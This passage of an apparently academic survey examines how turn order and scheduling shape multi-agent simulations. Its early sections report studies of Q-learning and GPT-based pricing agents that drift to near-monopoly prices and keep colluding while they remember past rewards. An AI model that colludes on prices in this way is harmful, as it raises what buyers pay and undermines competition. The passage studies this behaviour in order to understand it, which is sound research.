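Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, traced such failures to the way a program updates its estimates. In what they call asynchronous learning, a program learns only about the price it charged, while in synchronous learning it also works out what it would have earned at other prices. In their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, programs that gave no weight to future profits reached competitive prices with synchronous learning but could come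 close to monopoly prices with asynchronous learning.

The two-price market shows how this can happen. Suppose a program with δ = 0 has tried 1.47 only while its rival was charging 1.47, and 1.92 only while its rival was charging 1.92. It values the low price at 223 and the high price at 337, so it charges 1.92. If its rival has had the same experience, both stay there. Either could earn 368 by undercutting, but neither program will learn this unless it tries the low price again while the other is charging the high one. A synchronous learner would calculate the 368 without trying the low price, and would cut its price. Once both prices were low, it would calculate that raising its price alone would earn only 118, so it would keep its price low.

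More exploration should help, since a program that keeps experimenting will eventually try the low price again. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in a class of pricing games, Q-learning programs without memory end up at the competitive price if they never stop exploring. But the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as δ rises, so a simulation can stop long before the programs get there.

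The delay comes from the last term of the updating rule, which adds the discounted value of what the program can earn afterwards to its estimate for each price. Take δ = 0.95, a learning rate of 1 and a program without memory that has long earned 337 at the high price. Its estimate for that price is 337/0.05 = 6,740. If it now tries 1.47 and earns 368, its estimate for the low price becomes 368 + 0.95 × 6,740 = 6,771, and it switches. If the rival then cuts its price too, the program earns 223 and the estimate drops to 223 + 0.95 × 6,771 ≈ 6,655. This is below 6,740, so the program returns to the high price. Xu and Zhao show that repeated rounds of undercutting and returning gradually lower the inflated estimates for low prices, while random experiments raise them again. When they stopped at least one of the two programs from exploring unprofitable prices, the market became competitive within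 a manageable time.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated battery operators that buy and sell stored energy and see only past market prices and their own payoffs. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated strategy, could be the cause here too.

*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) describes another route to high prices, found by Hansen, Misra and Pai. Their programs ignored competitors and tested whichever prices might still prove most profitable. When demand contained little random noise, both programs tended to rate the same prices as promising and test them at the same time. They therefore had little data on what happened when one undercut the other, and never learned that undercutting was profitable.

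High prices between learning programs are therefore weak evidence of collusion, even when the programs have a memory they could use to punish each other. Poor learning can produce the same prices, whether or not the programs remember the last period.

### Other readings of the forced price cut

Forcing a price cut gives better evidence because it shows how a program responds. But den Boer and colleagues show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern of falling and recovering prices. In their simulations with two prices, many of the high prices did not depend on punishment.

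*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeats the test on 1,024 trained pairs and adds a forced price rise. A rise does the rival no harm, yet in 960 pairs the rival lowered its price, from 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and then raised it back, as it had after a forced cut. In 89% of the pairs, prices returned to the same long-run pattern from all 225 possible states. The programs may simply have learned a path back to their usual prices that happens to pass through low ones.

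The rise is inconclusive, because a genuine punishment rule can react to any departure. The simple rule in the two-price market also responds to an unexpected high price with 1.47. A harder test in the same paper matched the trained programs with an opponent that starts at a high price and punishes the first undercut forever. Of 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut it within the first few periods. So most had not learned to avoid price cuts in general, though they may have learned how their own partner would respond to them. Calvano and colleagues had found that coordination was mostly specific to the pair. When they gave trained programs new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20% before it recovered.

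Punishment does seem to keep prices high in some simulations. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a newer type of learning algorithm that can choose any price and reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where high prices lacked this support, a seller could usually gain only a few hundredths of a percent by deviating. Such a seller has failed to find its best price, but it forgoes so little profit that collusion is hard to distinguish clearly from poor learning.

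In the 2026 version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues accept that Q-learning can find collusive strategies, but only on timescales that do not matter to the firms. They add that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, coordination that suggests an explicit cartel.

### Taking turns to set prices

In all the two-seller pricing games above, the sellers set their prices at the same time. Klein considers this unrealistic because competing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same moment. Klein instead has two Q-learning programs take turns. Each price stays fixed while the other seller moves, so each program observes its rival's current price before setting its own.

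When sellers move simultaneously, a price cut is already in the past by the time the rival can react, so the rival has to remember it. With alternating moves the cut is still in effect, and Klein's programs chose their prices using only the rival's current price. They could punish a cut without any record of earlier periods, much as the agents in Hishiki and colleagues' moving crowd could react to a neighbour's current strategy with a memory of zero meetings. A test that deletes past prices would therefore not rule out punishment in this market.

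When only a few prices were available, the programs often settled on collusive strategies that punished price cuts. With more prices and the same turn order, they increasingly fell into cycles in which the two sellers undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply. Average prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level, but the sellers were generally not playing best responses to each other. Ballestero (2021), in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, added random cost changes to Klein's market, and profits stayed above the competitive level.

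Klein's programs took turns setting prices and used less information than those of Calvano and colleagues, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of turn order. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) kept the alternating moves and varied the memory, pairing a program with one period of memory with a partner that had zero, one or two. The simulations ended in a range of distinct prices and cycles, which an average price would hide.

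Asker and colleagues call a program "asynchronous" if it updates only the value of the price it charged. The term does not refer to the order in which sellers move, and such a program can be used whether they move at the same time or in turn.

### Language-model sellers

Language models don't need long training in the market, so they avoid the slow learning that weakens the case against Q-learning. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) ran pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It also wrote two short files, one for plans and one for insights, and its next prompt included both.

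The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. They tested two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs of each, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. Prices rose further when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability than when they included a statement that lower prices sell more. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

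To find out why, the researchers rewrote part of the agents' memory. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such choices, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, since the researchers did it each time and prices moved in opposite directions. The plans an agent reads therefore affect its price. But the experiment measured one choice at a time, so it does not show how far prices would have moved if both agents had carried such plans through a whole run.

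Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to lower their price after the rival had lowered its own. When the rival's price was 1.00 lower, the agent's price in the next period was about 0.10 lower under the wording that led to higher prices, and 0.02 lower under the other wording. This is consistent with agents punishing price cuts, but also with agents simply following the market.

The researchers removed the agents' files only in a market with a single seller, where there is nobody to collude with. The agent found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it had both its plans and its insights, in 11 without the plans, in 12 without the insights and in 6 without either. It could still see 100 periods of market history in every version. The test shows that the files help an agent price well. Deleting them in a market with two sellers would therefore be hard to interpret, since prices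 might change just because the agents had become worse at setting them.

Such experiments are slow to run in large numbers. The agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also see up to 100 periods of history and their own most recent strategy, and a single run of 1,000 periods takes two to three days.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) shortens the memory of colluding language-model agents, although these agents give verdicts instead of setting prices. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents earned rewards for colluding, which meant both accepting, until the researchers stopped the rewards without telling them. The table shows how often the pairs kept colluding over the next ten episodes.

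| What each agent remembered | Episodes 1–5 | Episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72% | 72% |
| The last five episodes | 24% | 0% |

When the agents remembered only the last two episodes, they stopped colluding as soon as the rewards ended, as they did when the researchers wiped their memory completely. When they remembered five, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Recent episodes of unrewarded collusion were not enough to keep it going. The test used only five starting histories and one model, but the pattern fits agents that kept colluding because they remembered being rewarded. Removing their memory ended the collusion, even though the memory that mattered was of a reward and not of a partner's betrayal.

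## Simultaneous, fixed and random turn order

Klein's pricing programs needed no memory to react to a rival's price cut, because they took turns and the cut was still in effect when they moved. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on the schedule as well as on its memory. Two simulations that call the same agents in the same sequence have different schedules if one reveals each move immediately and the other reveals all moves at the end of the round.

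### Five schedules

In the pseudocode below, `world` is everything the agents can observe, such as prices, messages or the units left in a shared store, and `decide` is one call to the language model or decision rule.

```
SIMULTANEOUS MOVES
for each round:
    snapshot = copy of world
    for each agent: choice[agent] = decide(agent, snapshot)
    apply all choices to world

FIXED ROTATION
for each round:
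    for agent in [1, 2, ..., n]:
        apply decide(agent, world) to world

FRESH RANDOM ORDER
for each round:
    for agent in shuffle([1, 2, ..., n]):
        apply decide(agent, world) to world

RANDOM PAIRS
repeat:
    a, b = two different agents drawn at random
    choice_a = decide(a, world)
    choice_b = decide(b, world)
    apply both choices to world

INDEPENDENT RANDOM TIMES
for each agent: next_time[agent] = random waiting time
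repeat:
    agent = the one with the earliest next_time
    apply decide(agent, world) to world
    next_time[agent] = next_time[agent] + random waiting time
```

| Schedule | What an agent can have seen when it decides | Turns per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | Earlier rounds, but nothing from the current one | One per round |
| Fixed rotation | Earlier rounds and the current moves of the agents ahead of it, who are always the same | One per round |
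| Fresh random order | Earlier rounds and the current moves of the agents ahead of it, who change every round | One per round |
| Random pairs | Earlier meetings, but not its partner's current choice | Varies by chance |
| Independent random times | Every move made before its own | Varies by chance |

Moves can be simultaneous even if the computer calls the agents one after another, as long as no agent sees a new move before all have acted. *Implementing Agents in JavaScript* (Kampik, 2025) shows this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. The program stores the cells' previous and next states separately, shows the agents only the previous state, and replaces it after the last agent has acted. In the distributed systems that Kampik describes as an alternative, the program processes each action as soon as it arrives. The order then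 depends on speed, so in a population that mixes fast and slow language models, the fast ones could regularly act first.

Simultaneous moves can also create oscillations. Suppose one agent says "bim", another says "tok", and each copies what the other said last. If they move together, they swap words every round and never agree, but if they take turns, they agree after one move. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, mention such oscillations as a risk of synchronised rounds, although their language-model agents behaved similarly when rounds were not synchronised.

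Drawing a new random order each round makes the spacing between an agent's turns vary. In a fixed rotation of five agents, each agent always waits through four other turns before acting again. With a random order, the wait can range from no turns, if the agent acts last in one round and first in the next, to eight, if it acts first and then last.

Under random pairing, agents also differ in how often they act. Axtell (2000), in *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems*, calculates that if a program draws one pair at a time from 100 agents, each agent takes part in 20 of 1,000 meetings on average, with a standard deviation of 4.43. The differences matter most at the start. In the letter game, 12 meetings are enough for all 24 agents to play once, but under random pairing a given agent has a (22/24)¹² chance, or about 35%, of not having played by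 then. An agent that hasn't played has an empty record, while others already have a history.

Agents can act at independent random times, as if each had its own alarm clock. Axtell calls this a Poisson clock because the number of times it rings in a period follows a Poisson distribution. The total number of actions therefore also varies from period to period.

Conversations allow further schedules. *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) offers six for its simulations of bargaining, court hearings and auctions. In two of them, a central agent, such as an auctioneer, speaks after each of the other participants' turns. In another two, a separate language model acts as coordinator. It either chooses the next speaker or has the agents draft replies privately, then publishes one and deletes the rest. A coordinator may make a conversation more natural, but it also makes the order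 depend on what the agents have said. If it tends to choose agents who are winning the argument, a comparison of early and late speakers will confuse the effect of speaking position with the effect of already winning.

### Order that enters unnoticed

Some studies randomise only part of the order. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which groups of language models chose short labels for online comments. They drew the first speaker at random for each discussion but kept the order within a round fixed, and they acknowledge that order effects may remain.

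If five agents speak in rotation from a random starting point, each is equally likely to speak first. But agent 2 speaks directly after agent 1 in four of the five possible orders, compared with one in five if the program shuffles the whole list. Agent 2 could seem unusually easy to persuade, or agent 1 unusually persuasive, just because of their positions in the list.

Parfenova and colleagues also leave some doubt about what the agents saw. Their text describes a shared memory of all prior turns, but their pseudocode, read literally, gives each agent the memory from the end of the previous round. That would make the moves simultaneous even though the agents take turns.

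Tie-breaking rules can also introduce order effects. If two agents simultaneously ask for the last unit in a store, the program needs a rule for who gets it, and the simplest rule favours the lower agent number. A programmer may adopt this rule without noticing. Python's `max` function, for example, returns the first of several equal values, so the agent listed first wins every tie. Drawing lots or dividing the unit equally would avoid this.

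After a simultaneous round, the program must still list the agents' replies in some order in the next prompt. If agent 1's reply always comes first and the model gives extra weight to whatever it reads first, agent 1 will have more influence even though all the agents moved at once. The same problem affects answer options. El and colleagues randomly placed the correct answer to a mathematics question under option A or option B, much as Ashery and colleagues shuffled their letters.

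### Three agents and ten units

Suppose agents A, B and C share a store that holds ten units at the start of every round. Each tries to take five units, and takes whatever is left if there are fewer than five.

| Schedule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order A, B, C | 5 every round | 5 every round | 0 every round |
| Fresh random order | 3.33 on average | 3.33 on average | 3.33 on average |
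| Simultaneous requests, equal division | 3.33 every round | 3.33 every round | 3.33 every round |
| Simultaneous requests, served by agent number | 5 every round | 5 every round | 0 every round |

Randomising the order makes the agents equal on average, but each round is as unequal as before. The first two agents to act still get five units each and the last gets nothing, though the same agent no longer always goes last. Over 30 rounds, an agent collects 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 13.

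Randomising the order can still change a collective outcome considerably. Suppose an agent shuts down after three empty rounds in a row. In the fixed order, C always shuts down after round 3, after which the other two get all they want. In a random order, the chance that any agent has shut down by then is 1 in 9. A researcher who counts survivors would find that randomising has a large effect, even though the last position is no better than before.

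Moving early can give an agent priority, because the store is still full, and influence, because later agents may react to its move. Moving late can also help, because a late agent knows more. Only simultaneous moves prevent agents from learning what others have done in the same round, but they do not necessarily remove priority, as the last row of the table shows.

An experimenter can therefore separate information from priority by collecting all requests at once and then serving them in random order. In this example, the outcome would match that of ordinary random turns, because every agent asks for five regardless of what it sees. If late agents asked for less when they saw the store running low, the outcomes would differ, and the difference would measure the effect of that information.

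In *Environment Updating and Agent Scheduling Policies in Agent-Based Simulators*, Mathieu and Secq (2012) advise designers to decide whether they need equity "in talk, in information or in resources". A random order gives every agent one turn per round and the same resources in the long run, but in any round some agents know more than others.

### Measuring a position effect

In the fixed order, A's advantage over C could come from A's position or from something about A. If C wanted only two units while A and B still wanted five, the fixed order would again give 5, 5 and 0, so the result would not show that C wanted less.

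A random order distinguishes the two cases. The table shows what each agent receives in each position when C wants two units.

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |

A simple statistical model describes the outcome for agent *i* in position *p* as

$$Y_{ip} = \mu + a_i + b_p + \varepsilon$$

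where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ the effect of the agent, $b_p$ the effect of the position and $\varepsilon$ chance variation. In a fixed order, each agent has only one position, so the data reveal the sum of $a_i$ and $b_p$ but not the two parts. If every agent occupies every position equally often, the researcher can estimate the position effect as

$$\hat{b}_p = \bar{Y}_p - \bar{Y}$$

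where $\bar{Y}_p$ is the average outcome in position *p* and $\bar{Y}$ the average over all positions. In the table, going last costs 2 − 3.33, or −1.33 units, and going first gains 0.67. The five-unit gap between A and C in the fixed order therefore consists of two units due to position and three due to how much each agent wants.

Every agent loses two units by going last instead of first, so the numbers fit the model perfectly. If a late turn hurts one agent more than another, the researcher should report the whole table and not just one effect per position. As with other measurements, the researcher should estimate the uncertainty from differences between runs. The estimate describes agents that cannot predict their position. An agent that always goes last might learn to behave differently from one that goes last occasionally.

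Trying every speaking order becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Manning and colleagues note that three agents have 3! = 6 possible orders and four have 4! = 24. Ten agents have 3,628,800. A random sample of orders only approximately balances how often each agent speaks in each position, and the imbalance can be large when cost limits the number of runs.

A small set of chosen orders can do better. For four agents, the rotation ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC puts each agent in each position once. But B directly follows A in three of these orders, and never directly follows C. A better set is

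- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

A set of turn orders can be balanced so that each agent occupies each position equally often and directly follows every other agent equally often. If the number of agents, *n*, is even, this needs only *n* orders, and each agent occupies each position once and directly follows each other agent once. If *n* is odd, 2*n* orders are enough. Ten agents would therefore need ten orders. If each run keeps one order throughout, the number of runs should be a multiple of the number of orders. The set doesn't balance longer sequences, such as who speaks two turns earlier.

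Even a program that shuffles the turn order may not shuffle it enough. Axtell warns that if one agent always acts just before another, the schedule alone can make their behaviour correlated. To see how much shuffling would prevent this, Axtell moved randomly chosen agents to new places in a list. Moving 25% of them gave almost half the population at least one new neighbour. Giving 90% of agents two new neighbours took more moves than there were agents, so a complete shuffle is the better method.

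### The dispute over cooperation on a grid

The best-known argument about turn order began with simulations of agents without memory, which Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. Their agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid, with one cooperator or defector on each square. In every generation, each player played against its neighbours and itself and added up its points. The highest scorer in each neighbourhood then took over the square at its centre, and all squares changed at the same moment. Cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely, in constantly changing patterns. For some payoffs, the share of cooperators settled at the same value whatever the starting arrangement.

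This suggested that living among neighbours could sustain cooperation without memory or punishment. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, suspected that the result depended on the simultaneous updates. They argued that most social settings have no global clock that makes everyone act together.

Huberman and Glance started with a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators and a single defector in the centre. With simultaneous updates, they reproduced one of Nowak and May's patterns at generation 217. Then they let at most one randomly chosen player change at a time, recalculating the scores as the grid changed. They set the pace so that the average player updated as often as before. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. The same happened from any starting grid with at least one defector.

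Simple arithmetic suggests how the schedule could have this effect. Suppose each player plays against its eight neighbours and itself. A cooperator earns 1 point from every cooperator it plays, a defector earns 1.9 points from every cooperator, and nobody earns anything from a defector. Suppose also that a long, straight border separates an area of cooperators from an area of defectors.

A defector on the border touches three cooperators and earns 5.7 points, while a cooperator there touches five others and earns 6, including one point from itself. Each border defector therefore has a higher-scoring cooperator next to it. With simultaneous updates, the whole row of defectors turns cooperative at once. The border is straight again, and the cooperators can advance another row.

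If only one defector changes, it becomes a lone cooperator in a row of defectors. The defectors on either side now touch four cooperators and earn 7.6 points, while the best cooperator nearby earns 7. On its next turn, the lone cooperator defects again, and the cooperators' advance stalls. A defector at an outer corner of its territory touches five cooperators and earns 9.5 points. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so the defectors keep expanding from their corners.

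The payoff matters as much as the schedule here. If defectors earn 1.7 points instead of 1.9, those beside the lone cooperator earn a total of 6.8 points, which is less than 7. The advance then holds, and cooperators can push back a straight border even one square at a time.

Huberman and Glance also tested whether delays in information might justify simultaneous updates. They kept the one-at-a-time schedule but let players compare outdated scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived, so the age of the information mattered as well as how many players changed at once. Under simultaneous updating, all players change at once and respond to scores from before any of them changed.

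In *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied that their essential results remained valid in continuous time. The results also held when the players had irregular positions in two or three dimensions, and when the highest scorer was more likely to take over a square but not certain to.

The two sides were partly defending different claims. Huberman and Glance showed that changing the update schedule could eliminate cooperation in a particular game, which is strong evidence against treating the patterns in that game as a general feature of social life. Their result does not show that cooperation among neighbours always needs a global clock, which is the broader conclusion that Nowak and colleagues disputed. One-at-a-time updating is also not always the realistic choice, since Huberman and Glance accepted that clocks and seasons synchronise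 some biological processes.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game*, simultaneous and one-at-a-time updates produced very similar levels of cooperation. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022) found in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* that mutual cooperation still evolves under a wide range of conditions when two players alternate instead of deciding at the same time.

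In the Snowdrift game, the update schedule can determine whether placing players on a grid raises or lowers cooperation. A player in this game does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. EvoLudo, an online collection of evolutionary simulations, includes a version where players cooperate with some probability. The grid lowered this probability from about 30% to 10% when players updated simultaneously, but promoted cooperation when they updated one at a time. If each player always cooperates or always defects, the schedule does not change the qualitative results, according to EvoLudo.

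### Equal and unequal numbers of turns

Axtell later showed that the number of turns each agent takes can matter even when the order is already partly random. In Axtell's simulated economy, workers decide how hard to work and whether to join another firm or start their own. In one version, each worker acted exactly once per period, and the program rearranged half the list of workers each time. In the other, workers acted once per period on average, so some acted several times and others not at all.

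Growth rates vary less among larger firms in real US data. Their standard deviation is roughly proportional to firm size raised to the power −1/6, so a firm 64 times larger has about half the variation. The model reproduced this pattern when the number of turns varied. When every worker had exactly one turn, the exponent changed to about +1/6, so a firm 64 times larger had about twice the variation.

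The equal schedule made the population less realistic, which Axtell attributes to large firms collapsing too quickly. Once a firm began to decline, all its workers reconsidered their jobs within one period, and each departure gave the others more reason to leave. When some workers happened to be inactive, they noticed the decline later and left more gradually.

Such a reversal is not typical. In *Mesa's Agent Activation*, a tutorial for a Python simulation library, 50 agents repeatedly give one unit of money to a randomly chosen agent. The tutorial uses this game to demonstrate that order matters, but the results hardly differ. The average Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, was 0.618 with a fixed order and 0.613 with a random one. The standard deviation was about 0.04 across 50 runs of each version, so chance easily explains the gap. Acting first brings no obvious advantage in this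 game, because recipients are random and agents don't compete for a limited supply.

Comer, Loerch and Axtell, in *Agent Activation in a Replication of the Zero-Intelligence Trader Double Auction Market*, likewise found that changing the schedule typically made only minor qualitative differences in a simulated market. Comer (2014), in *Who Goes First?*, rebuilt three published models from separate fields and tried several schedules in each. Some schedule changes had effects that were detectable only statistically, while others substantially changed how the model behaved. Many published model descriptions did not state the schedule, and some designers had never consciously chosen one.

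## What turn order changes among language-model agents

Taking turns gives an agent information about the current round, but a language model may not make good use of it. *DPBench* tests this with Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, a puzzle about shared resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat, so neighbours compete for the fork between them.

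On its turn, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. It sees how many meals it has eaten, what it holds and whether its two forks are free. After a meal, the program puts both forks back and the agent is hungry again. If every agent holds exactly one fork, nobody can eat, so the program records a deadlock and ends the run. Otherwise the run lasts 30 time steps.

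An agent could break a deadlock by putting its fork down, but the program stops before any agent can do so. The deadlock rate therefore measures how often groups deadlock, and some of those groups might have broken the deadlock if the program had kept running.

The benchmark has a simultaneous version and a sequential one, in which the agents act in a fixed rotation. The table shows the share of runs that ended in deadlock, with 95% intervals in brackets.

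| Agents | Runs per version | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Random choices | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

Gemini deadlocked in almost every run under one schedule and in none under the other. Changing the schedule had no detectable effect on Claude's deadlock rate, but with only 20 runs per version, the data can't rule out a fall of up to about 25 percentage points or a rise of up to about 35.

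All five models deadlocked more often than agents that chose at random, though GPT-5.2's rate is close enough to the random agents' rate that chance could explain the difference. Acting at the same time therefore does not by itself make deadlock especially likely. The models' choices must have had something in common that random choices lack.

### How taking turns breaks the symmetry

A deadlock occurs only when every agent holds its right fork or every agent holds its left. If all five see two free forks and reason the same way, they reach for the same side and each picks up a fork, because each fork is on the right of only one agent and on the left of only one other. In a *DPBench* example with three GPT-5.2 agents, each decided that a "consistent order" would help and took its right fork first, which caused a deadlock.

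The GPT-5.2 agents had nearly the right idea, but they ordered the sides instead of the forks. A well-known solution is to number the forks and have each agent pick up the lower-numbered of its two first. One agent then starts on the opposite side from the others, so the agents cannot all end up waiting for one another in a circle.

A simple rule shows how taking turns can prevent deadlock. Suppose each agent takes its right fork if both its forks are free, takes its second fork if it holds one and the second is free, and otherwise waits. If all five agents move simultaneously, each takes its right fork and they deadlock in the first step.

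Now let them take turns, with each agent's right fork being the next agent's left:

1. Agent 1 takes its right fork.
2. Agent 2 finds its left fork gone and waits.
3. Agent 3 takes its right fork.
4. Agent 4 finds its left fork gone and waits.
5. Agent 5 takes its right fork.
6. In the next rotation, agents 1 and 2 have to wait, but agent 3 finds its left fork free, takes it and eats.

Both versions use the same rule and differ only in schedule. Taking turns would not prevent deadlock by itself, because the group would still deadlock after five turns if every agent took its right fork whatever its neighbours had done. Turns help because the agent whose move would complete the deadlock can always see, before it acts, that one of its forks is already held by a neighbour.

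Claude's agents often failed to benefit from this warning. *DPBench* attributes the sequential deadlocks of Claude and Grok to a stronger tendency to wait by default, and suggests that a higher temperature or a prompt that discourages waiting would probably reduce them. Waiting can only be part of the explanation, because a deadlock cannot occur while any agent waits with empty hands. Waiting does harm when an agent holds one fork and could take the other, because its neighbour may then take that fork instead. The paper's experiments with different prompts used only Gemini, so they did not test the suggestion.

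### Thirty decisions or 150

The description of the sequential version is inconsistent about whether all five agents act in turn within a time step or only one does. The random agents' results suggest that only one does. These agents ignore what they see, so they should eat about as many meals per time step whether all five act in turn or simultaneously. But they ate 0.303 meals per time step in the simultaneous version and 0.048 in the sequential one, about a sixth as many.

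If so, agents make 150 decisions in a full simultaneous run but only 30, or six each, in a full sequential one. Fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for deadlock, which may partly explain why the random agents' rate fell from 13% to zero. This is less likely to explain Gemini's fall from 90%, because six turns each were enough for Claude's agents to deadlock in 60% of runs. Sequential runs of 150 time steps would make the comparison fairer.

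The same uncertainty applies to the apparent drop in productivity when agents take turns. GPT-5.2's agents ate 0.446 meals per time step when they moved together and 0.115 when they took turns. If each time step involved five decisions when they moved together and one when they took turns, the agents ate 0.089 meals per decision when they moved together, so taking turns was slightly more productive per decision. An engineer whose agents can work in parallel may still care more about meals per time step.

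The experiment also can't show whether acting early in the rotation is an advantage. The order never changes, and a sequential run with GPT-5.2 produced only about 3.5 meals, too few to share equally among five agents. The benchmark's fairness score is also of little help because it gives a perfect score to a group in which nobody eats. That may partly explain why Claude's agents scored 0.89 out of 1 in the sequential version despite their many deadlocks. Simultaneous moves don't remove priority either, because the lower-numbered agent wins when two reach for the same fork.

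### Avoiding deadlock while moving together

Groups can also avoid deadlock without taking turns. *DPBench* tested several changes to the simultaneous version on Gemini, with 20 runs of each.

| Change | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| No change (30 runs) | 90% (74–97) |
| Prompt omits the group's goals | 100% (84–100) |
| Prompt advises predicting what neighbours will do | 5% (1–24) |
| Prompt advises sometimes waiting before acting | 0% (0–16) |
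| Even-numbered agents start on the right, odd-numbered on the left | 0% (0–16) |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% (0–16) |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5% (1–24) |

The even–odd rule gives agents different instructions, so they no longer all reach for the same side. Several rounds of messages let agents learn one another's plans in time to respond, much as turns let them see one another's moves. Either change leaves almost no deadlocks for turn-taking to prevent, so the effect of the schedule depends on the prompt and communication as well as the model. Giving agents a memory of recent time steps made no detectable difference.

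Letting agents send one message per time step did not reliably reduce deadlock. Deadlock rose from 25% to 65% with GPT-5.2 and from 77% to 93% with Llama, fell from 70% to 60% with Grok, and barely changed with Gemini and Claude. Each message reached the neighbours one time step late, after its sender had acted. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the agents' actions also matched their stated intentions only 29% to 44% of the time.

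Group size also changes the deadlock rate, because the program records a deadlock only when every agent holds one fork. With ten agents moving simultaneously, the rate was 10% for Gemini and 17% for Llama. If each agent independently took its right fork with a probability of 0.9, all five agents in a small group would do so 59% of the time, and all ten in a larger group 35% of the time. The lower rate with ten agents is therefore weak evidence that larger groups coordinate better.

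Small groups have the opposite problem. In the February version, three GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 95% of simultaneous runs and in no sequential ones. The researchers later left groups of three out of the main paper because random agents in groups that size also deadlocked, about 60% of the time.

### Opinions revised at random times

Simultaneous moves might matter less in a discussion than when agents compete for forks, because two agents can hold the same opinion at once. El and colleagues studied groups of 32 agents that either answered a two-option mathematics question or said whether they agreed with a political statement. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and exchanged messages with other agents on a network. The prompt described some of these contacts as agents that the agent tended to agree with and others as agents it tended to disagree with.

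In the main experiment, all agents revised their opinions together, eight times. In an asynchronous version, GPT-4o-mini agents revised their opinions at independent random times. The program divided each of eight time steps into 1,000 cells and gave every agent a probability of 0.5/1,000 of acting in each cell. If two agents were selected in the same cell, the program ordered them at random. An agent therefore acted about four times per run on average.

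On its turn, the agent read the latest message from each contact, sent a message with its current answer, and then chose a new answer. Its contacts learned the new answer only when it acted again, on average two time steps later. Agents that acted later therefore received recent messages that could contain outdated answers. This delay is a milder version of the one Huberman and Glance introduced on their grid.

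El and colleagues wanted to know whether a simple statistical model could predict the group's behaviour. In the version for random update times, the expected opinion of agent *i* is

$$m_i(t+1) = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_i(t) + \varepsilon\tanh(h_i)$$

where $s_i(t)$ is its current opinion, +1 or −1, and $h_i$ combines the opinions of its contacts with its own leaning. The parameter ε is the probability that the agent reconsiders at least once during a time step. At an average of 0.5 updates per step, this probability is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39, although the researchers estimated ε from the data instead of fixing it.

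They fitted the model on one set of questions and predicted opinions on another, starting only from each agent's first answer. These predictions can be compared with a baseline that assumes every agent keeps its first answer throughout. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for GPT-4o-mini.

| Question and schedule | No change predicted | Fitted model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, updates together | 73.2 | 80.0 | 6.8 |
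| Political, random times | 78.3 | 80.4 | 2.1 |
| Mathematics, updates together | 58.6 | 70.0 | 11.4 |
| Mathematics, random times | 64.3 | 65.3 | 1.0 |

When agents acted at random times, the fitted model still beat every simpler prediction the researchers tried, but only narrowly. On networks not used for fitting, it improved on a prediction of no change by 1.6 points for political statements and 0.9 for mathematics.

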